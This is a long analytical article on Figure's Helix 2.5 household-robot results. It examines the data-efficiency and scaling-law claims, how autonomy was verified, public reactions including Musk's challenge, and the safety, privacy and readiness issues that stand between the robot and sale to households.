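Helix 2.5 needed half as much task-specific data to match the success rate of a Helix 02 policy that had trained where Figure tested it, 爱范儿 reports. According to 腾讯科技, Figure describes this as halving what it takes to specify a behaviour while extending the range of deployment 30-fold.

Data from the test site should be the most useful kind, since it shows the actual bed, lighting and floor. Helix 2.5 used none and needed less data overall. Helix 02 also started from a vision-language model, so this is the closest Figure has come to the second comparison in the table above, and the result favours Index.

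But this comparison was not a controlled experiment. Between the release of Helix 02 in January 2026 and Helix 2.5 in September, Figure changed the starting weights and the pretraining data, and may have improved its architecture and training methods. Any of these changes could have reduced the amount of data the robot needed. The task-specific data may also have been better. Recordings from several places would probably prepare a robot for new homes better than the same number from one room.

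爱范儿 and 腾讯科技 also don't report the amount of data for either model, the Helix 02 policy's success rate or the number of trials, so readers can't judge how close the match was. 腾讯科技 refers to one Helix 02 policy and one task, so the comparison may not cover all three chores. If Figure ran only 20 trials with Helix 02 and 60% succeeded, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points, and the true success rates could differ a lot in either direction despite being reported as "about the same".

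Halving the data may not halve the cost, because moving a robot and its operators between several homes costs more per hour than recording in one place. If each hour cost twice as much, there would be no saving.

The factor of 30 is the number of test homes divided by Helix 02's single site. If Figure had rented 60 homes and got the same success rate, it could have claimed a factor of 60 for the same robot. The calculation also assumes that Helix 02 would have failed in any other home. That may be nearly true, but 腾讯科技 and 爱范儿 don't mention a test of Helix 02 in the 30 homes.

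How the need for data grows with the number of homes is more informative. Let *D* be the task-specific data that Helix 02 needed for one chore in one home. If every new home required the same amount again, Helix 02 would need *nD* for *n* homes, while Helix 2.5 would need *D*/2 for any number of homes. For 30 homes, Helix 2.5 would therefore need one-sixtieth as much data, a greater reduction than either of Figure's factors suggests. This is the best case for Helix 2.5, because Helix 02 would probably have needed less data in each additional home as its training became more varied.

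This calculation leaves out the cost of Index. Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the time Index launched in August. Across three chores in 30 homes, that is about $167,000 per combination of chore and home, and recording on site would surely have been cheaper. But Figure can use the same videos for other chores and any number of homes. If Index could support 100 chores in 100,000 homes, the cost would be $1.50 per combination. Human video is therefore a sensible investment only if its benefits extend well beyond the three chores in the test.

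### Evidence from other robots

Training a vision-language-action model on human video alone is difficult, partly because engineers have to work out how a person's movements correspond to a robot's. Mixing human video with robot data can work better, but in experiments that did this, the human video began to help only once the model had been pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies.

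The likely explanation is that more varied pretraining makes the network represent human and robot actions similarly. After narrow pretraining, a human hand lifting a cup and a gripper lifting a cup produce quite different patterns inside the network, so learning about one has little effect on the other. When the patterns are similar, an example of a person lifting an unfamiliar cup can improve how the robot lifts it.

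This makes Figure's result more surprising, because Index contains human bodies but no variety of robots. Perhaps the wide range of homes and tasks in Index made up for that, and fine-tuning then linked human hands to the robot's. Figure 03 also resembles a person more than most robots do, with five fingers on each hand and cameras in its head, which made the link easier to learn. Or training on Index may have mostly improved the network's vision, which would help the robot even if the network never connected the robot's fingers with human ones. Fine-tuning the same base network for a wheeled robot with two-jawed grippers would help decide between these explanations. If the benefit came mainly from vision, most of it should remain on the new robot.

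*HumanNet* compared human video with robot data more directly, and the video gave better results. But there were ten times as many hours of video as of robot data, so the result can't show which kind of data is better per hour.

*λ0* is a more specific test of transfer to a humanoid than Figure's, because its robot handled objects that had appeared only in the human demonstrations. But its 40 trials are little evidence of how well the approach would work across a whole household.

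Nvidia's results with GR00T 2 give a better idea of how much human video adds when a robot has other data to learn from. Human video raised the robot's average progress from 50% to 70%, a substantial improvement but far smaller than the sevenfold rise in Figure's experiment. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since average progress gives credit for unfinished tasks. The rest may be because a robot that already averages 50% progress without human video has less room to improve than one that almost always fails.

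## Whether more human video will bring better robots

Human video clearly helped Helix 2.5. To find out how much more of it would help, Figure pretrained four models on different amounts of Index and measured how well each predicted the robot's movements. The predictions improved each time the amount of video doubled. Figure calls this relation a scaling law, and it has committed $3.5 billion to computing power because it expects its robots to keep improving with scale.

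### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a regular relation between a measure of error, called the loss, and the amount of data, computing power or model size. For data, it usually takes the form of a power law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *D*ᵅ

*L* is the loss and *D* is the amount of data. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, *A* is the extra error when *D* is 1, and α sets how fast that extra error shrinks as *D* grows.

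If *E* is 0.10, *A* is 0.40 and α is 0.3, the loss with one unit of data is 0.500. Doubling the data three times lowers the loss to 0.425, then 0.364, then 0.314. Each doubling removes about 19% of the extra error, so each improvement is smaller than the last and takes more data. Halving the extra error takes about ten times as much data.

Such curves became well known through language models. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) links much of the recent progress in AI to larger training sets. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while today's biggest models train on tens of trillions. 极客公园 explains that because the loss fell predictably for a long time, a company could train some small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a larger one would perform before paying to train it. Robot developers have rarely been able to plan this way. Even after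 making a robot good at one task, they could hardly tell whether ten times as much data would improve its performance on others.

### Figure's four models

Figure trained four models of the same size on nested subsets of Index, so each larger subset contained all the video in the smaller ones. The largest subset was eight times the size of the smallest. Figure then fine-tuned all four models on the same task-specific data and measured their held-out loss, which is how far their predictions were from the robot's recorded movements in data kept out of training.

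Before training the largest model, Figure predicted its loss from the results of the three smaller ones. 腾讯科技 reports that the prediction was off by 0.54% of the full range, which is presumably the total fall in loss from the smallest model to the largest. In the example above, the loss falls by 0.186, so an error of 0.54% would be about 0.001. The percentage measures how accurately Figure predicted the loss, not how low the loss was or how well the robot does chores.

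A power law with three unknown numbers can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and gradually level off, so only the fourth run tested it. That test was still demanding, because a line fitted to the first three results in the example, assuming each doubling lowers the loss by the same amount, would have missed the fourth by about 11% of the range. Figure's forecast was far more accurate, which is good evidence that the curve held for one more doubling.

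In its launch post for Index, Figure said it was "on a path to 100x". That would take between six and seven more doublings, and the curve could flatten during any of them.

The gains from more human video might flatten, in part because the model's size is fixed and a network of a given size can learn only a limited amount. Figure could build a larger one, but 腾讯科技 points out that the company's experiment did not test whether that would help. A larger network would also have to run fast enough to control a robot. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a robotics benchmark, but took 18.56 seconds for each inference, 易 reports. A fast version of Nvidia's GR00T 2 needs about an eighth of a second to predict a movement.

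The variety of the video also matters. In a study with more than 40,000 demonstrations, Fanqi Lin and colleagues found that robots improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, according to The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI*. More demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. Figure presumably added new homes as well as hours when it enlarged its subsets of Index, and eight times as much video from the same kitchens would probably have helped much less.

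### How a small fall in error can transform a long chore

中财网 (2026), in *Figure Helix 2.5突破零样本泛化 人形机器人量产拐点临近*, cites analysts who saw a strict power law between the scale of pretraining and performance, but the curve that Figure reported was for loss, a measure of prediction error. Owners care about finished chores, and 腾讯科技, 极客公园 and 智东西 do not report how many each of the four models completed. The rise from 8% to 56% doesn't show how chore completion changes with scale, because most of the rise could have come from the first small portion of Index.

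In the best case, the robot's success rate could improve much faster than the model's loss, because small differences in reliability compound over a long chore. If a chore has 100 steps that must all succeed, cutting the failure rate per step from 2% to 1% raises the chance of completing the chore from 13% to 37%.

This relation also allows a rough estimate of what 100 times as much video might achieve. If *p* is the chance of failing at a step and *k* the number of steps, the success rate is roughly

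e^(−*kp*)

Assume that *p* shrinks in proportion to the loss and that the loss has no floor (*E* = 0). Starting from 56%, the result then depends on α:

| α | Failures per step, compared with now | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 94% |

These values of α are only illustrations, and reports on Figure's experiment do not give the real one. The difference between them is large enough to decide whether the investment makes sense. High reliability also requires far more video under a power law. With α at 0.3, reaching 90% would take about 300 times as much video as now, and reaching 99% would take more than 700,000 times as much. Much of the improvement would have to come from better hands, sensors or training methods.

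### How loss can fall while success stalls

Loss is an average over every moment in a recording, and most moments are easy. While folding a towel, the robot spends much of its time moving its arms through the air, where a small error does no harm, but the fold may depend on a brief moment when the fingers close on a corner.

Suppose the average error is 0.10 in the easy 99% of moments and 0.50 in the critical 1%, which gives an overall loss of 0.104. If more video reduces the error in the easy moments to 0.08 but doesn't improve the critical ones, the loss falls by 19%, to 0.084, and the robot moves more smoothly but still drops the towel.

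A model can even get a lower loss by predicting a worse movement. For example, half the recordings might show the robot passing a coffee table on the left, coded as −1, and half on the right, coded as +1. A model that always predicts −1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A model that always predicts 0 would send the robot straight into the table, but its squared error is only 1.

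Held-out loss also doesn't measure how small errors compound, because each prediction usually starts from a situation that a competent operator reached. A lower loss therefore doesn't show that the robot would get better at recovering after it pulls a duvet onto the floor.

### Whether robots improved in other studies

The best evidence that more human video improves real robots comes from Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*. The researchers, from Nvidia and two American universities, collected 20,854 hours of egocentric video. They pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how well each predicted the wrist and hand movements of people in videos kept out of training. The loss followed a log-linear law, meaning that every doubling lowered it by about the same amount:

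*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*)

The formula gives sensible values if *D* is in thousands of hours. The fit had an *R*² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line.

Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a robot with two arms and human-like hands. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle cap, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. Its average task completion score rose at every step from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The accounts of Figure's experiment don't include a result like this, which is more valuable than the loss curve because it measures what the robot did.

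But the tests took place in a controlled setting. Before each trial, operators matched the objects' positions to an image of the intended starting layout. The score also included partial credit. The experiment shows that human video improved the robot's dexterity, but it does not show that the robot could work in 30 different bedrooms.

Neither trend can continue indefinitely. The completion score rose by about 0.095 per doubling, so at that pace it would reach its maximum of 1 at about 165,000 hours. The loss is a squared error, which can't go below zero, so its line has to bend before the formula reaches zero at about 3 million hours. Because the published numbers are rounded, that point could be anywhere from about 1 million to 18 million hours. At its launch rate, Index took in 3 million hours of uploads about every ten weeks, so Figure may already have enough video to reach the part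 of the curve that earlier studies could not measure. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, says that how far the trend extends is still an open question.

Other groups have found similar curves. *HumanScale* (2026) measured almost the same thing as Figure: a robot model's error in predicting actions after fine-tuning. *Motus2* (2026) used video from stereo cameras, which capture depth. The largest study, Dyna-2, used a million hours of video and is summarised in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026).

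| Study | Hours of human video | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Undisclosed, over an eightfold range | Error in predicting robot movements | Fell with each doubling |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Error in predicting human movements, and task completion | Error fell log-linearly, completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *HumanScale* | 100 to 5,000 | Error in predicting robot movements | Fell roughly log-linearly |
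| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 | Error in predicting human movements | Fell roughly log-linearly |
| Dyna-2 | Up to 1 million | Error in predicting robot movements, and task performance | Both improved |
| GR00T 2 | Up to 403,000 | Average progress on 72 robot tasks | Rose from 50% to 70% |

Together, these studies make it very likely that Figure's curve is real, but it covers a rather narrow range compared with *HumanScale*, which increased the amount of video 50-fold. *HumanScale*'s fit was looser than Zheng and colleagues', with an *R*² of 0.86 for tasks in the training data and 0.94 for new ones.

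*Open-HumanWAM* used a stricter test, comparing how often robots completed tasks in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. It found that the diversity of the video mattered as well as its length. If hours and variety increased together in Figure's experiment, Figure could not have separated their effects. To do so, it would need to compare datasets of equal length, one from many homes and one from few. Academic groups can run such comparisons on open datasets such as EgoVerse, though on a much smaller scale than Index allows.

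### What a few demonstrations can add

A few demonstrations of a task may sometimes improve a robot more than additional human video. Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. 易 reports that it succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. This gain was larger than the gain from hundreds of thousands of hours of human video in Nvidia's test on 72 tasks, although the two tests used different measures.

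Zheng and colleagues taught a robot to fold a shirt with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and it scored 88%. Pretraining probably made those demonstrations so effective. The model had first trained on the large video collection, then on about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings made with matching cameras. The model failed when either stage was left out.

This suggests a compromise for Figure between collecting far more video and retraining the robot from scratch in each home. An owner might accept a robot that needs someone to guide it through five examples of making an awkward bed. The robot would no longer be doing the task zero-shot, but guiding it could be cheaper than collecting enough video to cover every awkward bed in advance.

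### Whether Figure measured it first

Figure calls its curve the first human-to-robot transfer scaling law measured on a humanoid, but the idea of a scaling law for robots is older. In 2025, the robotics company Generalist presented GEN-0, a model whose performance improved as its size, pretraining data and computing power increased, according to 极客公园.

Seven months before Figure's announcement, Zheng and colleagues had also linked human video to a humanoid's performance. Their main robot, the Galaxea R1 Pro, has a humanoid upper body on wheels, and they kept its base and torso still. They also tested a Unitree G1, which has legs, but did not measure a scaling law on it. By June 2026, *HumanScale* had measured robot prediction error after fine-tuning.

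Figure's claim is therefore too broad if a humanoid can have wheels. It is plausible for a robot that walks and controls its whole body, since none of these earlier studies reported such a curve for one. Extending the pattern to walking robots is useful because errors in leg movements can make them fall, but Figure was not the first to discover that robots benefit predictably from more human video.

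### The $3.5 billion commitment

Figure is committing an initial $3.5 billion to a deal with the computing provider Nscale, 极客公园 reports. The first processors are due in the second half of 2027, and the long-term plan allows for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The commitment is roughly three times what Figure raised in its last reported funding round, and much larger than the $1 billion the company promised in August to spend on data and computing over the following year.

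"It's time to scale up," Adcock said at the end of the announcement video, as quoted by 腾讯科技. If Figure is right, most of the 183 failures in the 30 homes will disappear with more video, larger models and longer training. According to 极客公园, the strongest evidence against this view would be a success rate that stays near half while Index keeps growing. If the loss kept falling while the success rate stayed there, Figure would be optimising a poor measure of housework. If the loss also stopped falling, Figure would need to find out whether the limit was the size of the model or the video itself.

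Small improvements will be hard to detect. With 420 trials per model, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance, so doubling the video once might help without visibly raising the success rate. Comparing models trained on very different amounts of video would be more informative. Figure could start by testing the smallest and largest of its four models, which differ eightfold in the amount of video, on the same chores in the same homes.

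## What outsiders can verify and how they received the claim

Figure designed, staffed and scored the 30-home test itself. Anyone can watch some of the work on video and check the arithmetic, but no outside group is known to have repeated the test. Modern Robotics & A.I. pointed out in December 2026 that none of Figure's home demonstrations had been independently tested.

### What counts as autonomous

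A robot works autonomously if its software chooses every movement from sensor readings and nobody steers or corrects it during the task. In teleoperation, a person chooses the movements. The two can look identical on video because the operator may be in another room.

A person can also take over briefly. For example, if a duvet snags on the bed frame, an operator could spend ten seconds freeing it by remote control, then let the policy finish making the bed. The policy would have done most of the task, but would have failed without the operator. Figure counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A snagged duvet is not a safety problem, and PyTorchKR and 腾讯科技 don't mention a separate rule for that kind of help. Figure presumably didn't allow it, since Adcock describes the robot as working on its own.

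Figure also uses "autonomy" to describe the design of its network. Its post introducing Helix 02, titled "Full-Body Autonomy", describes one network that takes in all the sensor readings and controls all the joints. A robot with separate programs for walking and grasping could be just as free of human control.

A robot can work without an operator and still be inflexible. If it only replays a recorded movement, it will miss a towel that someone has moved. Figure's staff did not place the toys, towels and bedding in fixed positions in the 30 homes, so replayed movements would almost never have worked. Vladimir Gubailovsky wrote in the Russian outlet TechInsider that the robot's actions were still limited to a fixed programme. That is fair if he meant that the robot was limited to the three chores, but wrong if he meant that its movements were fixed.

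### What people did in the homes

Scattering the toys and messing up the beds does not count against the robot's autonomy, because it only created work for the robot. But in the living-room video that 智东西 describes, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys. The robot still chose its own movements, but it didn't have to find the basket or fetch it from another room. Figure's definition of a tidy living room only required the toys to end up in the basket, so the help was within the rules, but the robot would be less useful if its owner had to be there to hand over the basket. It is unclear whether someone handed over the basket in all 140 living-room trials or only for the video.

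Staff also stood by to stop the robot if it became dangerous. Each stop counted as a failure, so stepping in could not raise the success rate. However, good results under supervision do not show that the robot is safe to leave alone.

腾讯科技 describes a demonstration in which the robot tidied the living room, made the bed and folded towels one after another in the same home. Each chore had its own policy, so a person or another program must have switched between them. The robot therefore performed each chore autonomously but may not have chosen which one to do next.

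Secret teleoperation is unlikely. Figure would have had to either hide it from everyone who worked in the 30 homes or tell them about it, and a company willing to cheat would probably have reported a failure rate below 44%. 爱范儿 states in its headline that nobody teleoperated the robot, but that claim comes from Figure's account, and the video can't confirm it.

### What four hours of video can show

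Adcock introduced the long video as "4 hours of our robot doing zero-shot work in 30 rental homes". The video is too short to show even all the successful towel trials at normal speed, so it must be a selection. Adcock doesn't explain in his post how Figure chose the footage or say whether it includes failures.

The video is good evidence that the robot can do these chores in a variety of real rooms, but viewers can learn little from it about how often the robot succeeds, because even a bad policy produces some good footage. The policies without pretraining on Index failed 92% of their trials but still succeeded 35 times. At three minutes each, those successes would fill an hour and three quarters of video.

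Publishing video of all 420 Helix 2.5 trials would be practical. The trials would have lasted about 72 hours in total if each had used its full time limit, and many must have been much shorter. Viewers could then count the successes themselves, see what went wrong in the 183 failures, and check how often people helped.

Few of the people who heard about the test seem to have looked at the evidence. An archived copy of Adcock's thread shows 1.4 million views for the opening post, which included a short video, 219,000 for the post with the four-hour video, and 39,000 for the post linking to the written account.

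### What Figure published and what it kept

Figure's written account is unusually detailed for a company announcement. According to PyTorchKR, it gives the success conditions, time limit and number of successes for each chore, and includes an appendix on how Figure graded the quality of the work. Because Figure published counts as well as percentages, PyTorchKR was able to notice that the text and the chart gave different success rates for the policies without pretraining.

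But these numbers are totals. A record of each trial would also let outsiders check whether the two kinds of policy had worked in the same homes equally often.

Figure has not released the network's weights, the task-specific data or Index. Without the data, nobody else can check that the test towels were not in the recordings used for fine-tuning. Even with the weights, outsiders would need a Figure 03 to repeat the chores, because the policy was trained for that robot.

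The scaling law would be much easier to verify. If Figure shared the four models and the held-out recordings, an outside laboratory could calculate the held-out loss on an ordinary computer, without entering any homes.

腾讯科技's long report on the announcement quotes only Adcock and the company's post. Much of the other coverage also retells Figure's account, so articles that repeat the 56% do not independently confirm it. Retelling also introduces errors. Gubailovsky's article credits the robot with dusting, which was not one of the three chores, and Koetsier gives the upload rate for Index as 55 minutes of video per second, while 腾讯科技 gives it as 35.

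### Enthusiasm and disappointment

Koetsier was among the most enthusiastic. He called the rise from 9% to 56% "a massive leap" and wondered whether the robot could reach 95% in a few more months. He also wrote that Figure could forecast "performance gains" to four decimal places, but Figure forecast the loss, not performance.

Reaching 95% would be much harder than the first gain suggests. Under the illustrative power law with α = 0.3, it would take roughly 3,200 times as much human video, far more than a few more months of uploads could supply.

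Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, told French readers that the robot had cleaned 30 homes with almost no problems, and took this as a sign of how fast such models are improving. The point about improvement is reasonable, but the claim of almost no problems is hard to reconcile with 183 failures in 420 trials. It shows how easily a report that a robot worked in 30 homes can be retold as a report that it worked well in all of them.

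Other people were unimpressed by the chores. 爱范儿's reviewer had in mind friends who saw only a robot folding towels, making beds and picking things up, all of which robots had done before. The reviewer disagreed because earlier robots had not done these chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. A viewer can't tell from a single clip whether a room is unfamiliar to the robot, because a made bed looks the same either way. The reviewer still found three chores too few and wanted to see the robot cook or wipe mirrors.

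Nikolai Ensslen objected on grounds of reliability, demanding that a robot work every time in a new place. That standard is sensible for a product that owners leave unsupervised at home, but it is a poor measure of research progress, because a robot whose success rate rose from 8% to 99% would still fail it.

Modern Robotics & A.I. took a position between these two, calling the 56% "a real result" but noting that the robot failed or stalled in nearly half its attempts. Figure's conclusion was more modest than some of the coverage. According to 腾讯科技, the company wrote that general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem and described Helix 2.5 as first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from human experience and use them in new places.

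### Elon Musk and the apple

The most public challenge came from Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a competing humanoid called Optimus. At the TomorrowX summit on 18 November 2026, he said that most demonstrations of humanoid robots were staged and relied on pre-programmed movements. He gave the example of a robot that picks up an apple from a table but might no longer find it if someone moved the table. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, Musk thinks a truly autonomous robot should notice that the table and the apple have moved and adjust its grasp.

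Adcock replied on 23 November with a 41-second video. In it, a Figure 03 takes an apple from a table on request and puts it back. A person then moves the table with the apple on it and asks for the apple again. The robot walks to the table's new position and picks up the apple. Müller reports in *Figure AI* that Adcock called this "zero shot and fully autonomous" and said the robot had no specific training for the scene.

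Müller points out that the video may not match what Musk had in mind, because Musk did not specify whether the robot is already moving when the table shifts. In Figure's video, the table moves between two requests, so the robot can start from a new image. If the table moved while the hand was reaching for the apple, the robot would have to correct a movement in progress. A policy as fast as the first Helix, which issued 200 commands a second, should be able to do this in principle. If someone pushed the table at half a metre per second, the apple would move only 2.5 mm between commands. Figure could have settled the question by having the person push the table while the robot was reaching.

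The clip counters the specific example Musk gave, since a robot that only replayed a recorded movement would have reached for the table's old position. But it is weak evidence of reliability, because even if the robot succeeded only once in ten attempts, Figure would get a good clip after ten takes on average. 快科技 also cautions that 41 seconds of video can't show how the robot would cope with every unfamiliar place, or independently confirm that it was working without human control.

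The new clip with the apple adds little for anyone who accepts the results from the 30 homes, because moving a table a short distance is a much smaller change than a different house with different furniture. Those who suspect that Figure staged the earlier test have no more reason to trust the clip, because it also comes from Figure and only Figure knows the conditions under which it was filmed.

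Musk is not a neutral critic, since Tesla is developing its own robot, Optimus. Müller finds his criticism a little ironic given Tesla's history of supposedly autonomous demonstrations. In October, Musk said that Tesla lacked training data for Optimus and needed 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practising in an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). He has promised to show Optimus at work within a month or two, without staging or pre-programmed movements. Viewers will have the same difficulty verifying that video unless Tesla lets outsiders set up the scene.

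Reactions to Adcock's clip on X were mixed, Müller reports, with some users praising Figure's progress.

### The dispute over BMW

Figure had already faced a dispute over its public claims about its work at BMW's factory in South Carolina. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Adcock had described a fleet of robots working in the plant, whereas BMW said that only one was working there at a time. Adcock rejected the article and threatened legal action.

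Figure's later totals for the project are consistent with a small deployment. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, reports that the company's robots worked ten-hour shifts over 11 months, running for more than 1,250 hours and loading over 90,000 parts. That is sustained work, at about 72 parts an hour. But one robot working such shifts every weekday for 11 months would be on duty for about 2,400 hours, so a single robot at a time could have done all of it in roughly half the available hours.

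This matters for Helix 2.5 because BMW could contradict Figure's account. In the 30 homes, Figure rented the buildings, supplied the objects and employed the staff, so there was no customer who could dispute its account.

A Forbes profile in October 2026, which Modern Robotics & A.I. quotes, made the broader criticism that a wide gap remained between what Figure's robots could do and what Adcock said they would do next. That is a reason to discount his forecasts, but a much weaker reason to doubt a count of completed trials. Helix 2.5's 56% is a specific claim about past results, and an independent test could show it to be wrong.

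### What an independent test would need

An outside evaluator would have to control the parts of the test that could favour Figure. The evaluator would choose the homes, preferably at random from a list of volunteers, and publish the reasons for rejecting any. Buying the toys and towels independently would also help. Ordinary towels might still resemble those in the training data, so the evaluator could have a few sewn for the test to ensure that they were new.

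Figure would need to freeze the weights before learning which homes the evaluator had chosen. It could prove it did by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that would change if anyone altered them. The evaluator could then check the hash against the weights on the robot at the start and end of the test.

To rule out teleoperation, the evaluator could block the robot's wireless connection and leave only an emergency stop. Sacra reports that Helix runs entirely on processors inside the robot. If this is also true of Helix 2.5, cutting the connection should not change its success rate. Continuous recordings from several angles would show any physical help, and a log could list everything Figure's technicians did between trials, such as changing a battery or repairing a finger.

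A modest test would be enough to check the main claim. With six trials in each of ten homes, a result of 56% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, or 18 if results within each home were fairly similar. Either margin is too wide to distinguish 56% from 45%, but narrow enough to rule out a success rate of 8%. Measuring the success rate to within 5 points would take about 380 independent trials, nearly as many as Figure ran.

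Testing the claim about Index would also require the policies without pretraining. The evaluator could run the two kinds of policy in random order in each home, without telling the people who scatter the toys or judge the beds which kind was running. But outsiders would still have to trust Figure that pretraining was the only difference between the policies. Full replication would require access to Index and a great deal of computing power to retrain both kinds of policy from the original data.

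Figure has moved on to newer models, so there may be little time left to check the 56% result. Modern Robotics & A.I. suggests that independent results for the next model, Helix 3, would be more informative than another video. They would give customers a better idea of what the robot can do now, but they could not show whether Helix 2.5 finished 237 of its 420 trials.

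## How far the robot is from sale to households

Figure does not yet sell or lease robots to households. Before it can, the robot needs to finish chores without someone watching, do enough of them to be worth having, and avoid hurting people or pets. Owners would also have to accept its cameras, afford it and be able to get it repaired. Salvador writes that the 30-home results "leave a substantial gap between demonstrations and dependable household work". The gap is widest in reliability and safety, while speed is hardly a problem.

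### Three chores a day

If a family asked for all three of the tested chores every day, the robot would attempt 21 a week. At the success rates from the 30 homes, it would fail about four times a week with the toys, nearly three times with the towels and just over twice with the bed, for a total of about nine failures a week, or 40 a month.

At about 91 chores in an average month, one failure a month corresponds to a success rate of 98.9%. To reach that rate, the robot would have to fail about one-fortieth as often as it did in the test. To clear a room of 14 toys that reliably, it could miss only about one toy in 1,270, compared with roughly one in 16 now. Even with an average of one failure a month, about 8% of months would have three or more failures if failures were independent.

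Most of these failures might be harmless, such as a toy left under the sofa, but having to check every chore would be a bigger nuisance for the family. If the robot could detect and report its failures, they could rely on the roughly 12 chores it finished each week without checking them. A robot with a 56% success rate and accurate reports might be more useful than one that succeeds 80% of the time and reports every chore as done. Figure's success rate doesn't measure how accurately the robot reports its failures.

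Some failures could do more damage when nobody is home to stop the robot than they did in the supervised trials. For example, a robot that has caught the duvet on a bedside lamp may keep pulling.

### Speed and range of chores

The test's time limits add up to about half an hour for all three chores, a tenth of the five hours that Figure 03 can run on a charge. That is fast enough if the owner is at work. But if someone has to stay and watch the robot, it saves no time, because most people could do all three chores themselves in less than half an hour.

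Three chores are a small part of housework, which also includes cooking, washing up and cleaning the bathroom. Figure expects to add chores by collecting more data. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes how an earlier version of Helix learned to separate stacked plates and turn a glass over between its hands, but Figure still has to show that such skills work in unfamiliar homes.

Some chores also need a much higher success rate than others. Dropping a toy wastes a few seconds, but a robot that broke one item in 100 would break something in about every fourth dishwasher load of 25 items. Cooking also involves heat and knives. The three chores in the test were a sensible place to start partly because towels, bedding and most toys survive a fall.

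### A heavy robot that has to balance

Figure 03 weighs 61 kg, about as much as a small adult, and has to keep adjusting its balance to stay upright. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at a speed of

*v* = √(3*gL*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. For a height of 173 cm, that is about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h. A robot that bends its knees or puts out its hands would land more gently, but only if its motors and software are still working.

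This makes an emergency stop difficult. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to a table usually makes it safer, but a humanoid without power falls over. If a rigid robot of this height lost power while leaning by 2 degrees, it would be leaning by 30 degrees little more than a second later. A safer response is to crouch or sit down, which requires the robot to keep its power, sensors and balance control during the emergency.

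In Helix 02, a neural network trained in simulation controlled the robot's balance. If Helix 2.5 kept this design, Figure would have to show that the network behaves safely in situations its engineers never tried, such as a dog running between the robot's feet. Engineers can inspect hand-written code line by line, but they can't tell from a network's millions of weights what the robot will do in such a situation.

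Children make the problem harder, and a living room covered in toys probably has a child nearby. A toddler might grab the toy the robot is reaching for, or crawl behind the robot as it steps back from the sofa. Figure 03's foam padding and sensitive fingertips should reduce injuries from pinching, but they offer little protection if the robot falls on someone.

A lighter robot is less dangerous if it falls. NEO, a household humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, weighs about 30 kg and can lift almost 70 kg, according to heise's *Humanoid robot Neo to help in households from 2026*. At the same speed, it would hit the floor with about half the energy of Figure 03, but its arms could still hurt someone.

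### Safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots and requires manufacturers to consider hazards such as collisions and instability. But it dates from long before companies were preparing to put walking humanoids into ordinary homes, and it has no detailed test for a robot that falls when it loses power.

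In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively control their balance. It is for industrial robots, which work in places where employers can train the staff and keep visitors out, whereas a family can't train a two-year-old or keep the child out of the home. ISO's guidance on contact between industrial robots and people is also limited for homes with children, because its force limits are based partly on when adults feel pain.

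In the United States, companies generally do not need federal approval to sell a consumer product, so Figure could probably start selling the robot before a suitable standard exists. It would still face recalls and lawsuits if the robot hurt someone. A standard would mainly help buyers, who have no practical way to test how a robot falls, and insurers, who need a basis for setting prices.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

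In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at Figure, sued the company. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull", Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. A Figure spokesperson replied that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. The case has not yet gone to trial.

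A household robot's safety depends on how reliably it limits its speed and force near people, including when a sensor or motor fails. A robot that carries 20 kg needs motors powerful enough to injure someone, so that strength is not by itself a defect. Many industrial robots could kill a person, but factories keep people away from them, whereas a household robot has to work beside people.

A verdict might not show whether Figure's robots are safe, because the court could decide whether Figure fired Gruendel unfairly without deciding whether he was right about the danger. He also sued only a month after Figure unveiled Figure 03, so some of his warnings may concern earlier robots. Impact tests by an independent laboratory, using a dummy fitted with force sensors, would be better evidence about the current robot.

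### Privacy, price and repair

People who film for Index choose when to turn on the camera, but a household robot needs its cameras on whenever it works. If Figure uses the robot's recordings to improve its models, it will be training them on data from inside customers' homes.

1X promises that owners can set "no-go" zones for NEO and have it blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. These measures help, but a no-go zone also prevents the robot from doing chores there, such as making the bed, and blurring faces doesn't hide a bank statement on the kitchen table. Processing images inside the robot and deleting them after each chore would protect owners better, though the company would lose much of the data it wants for training.

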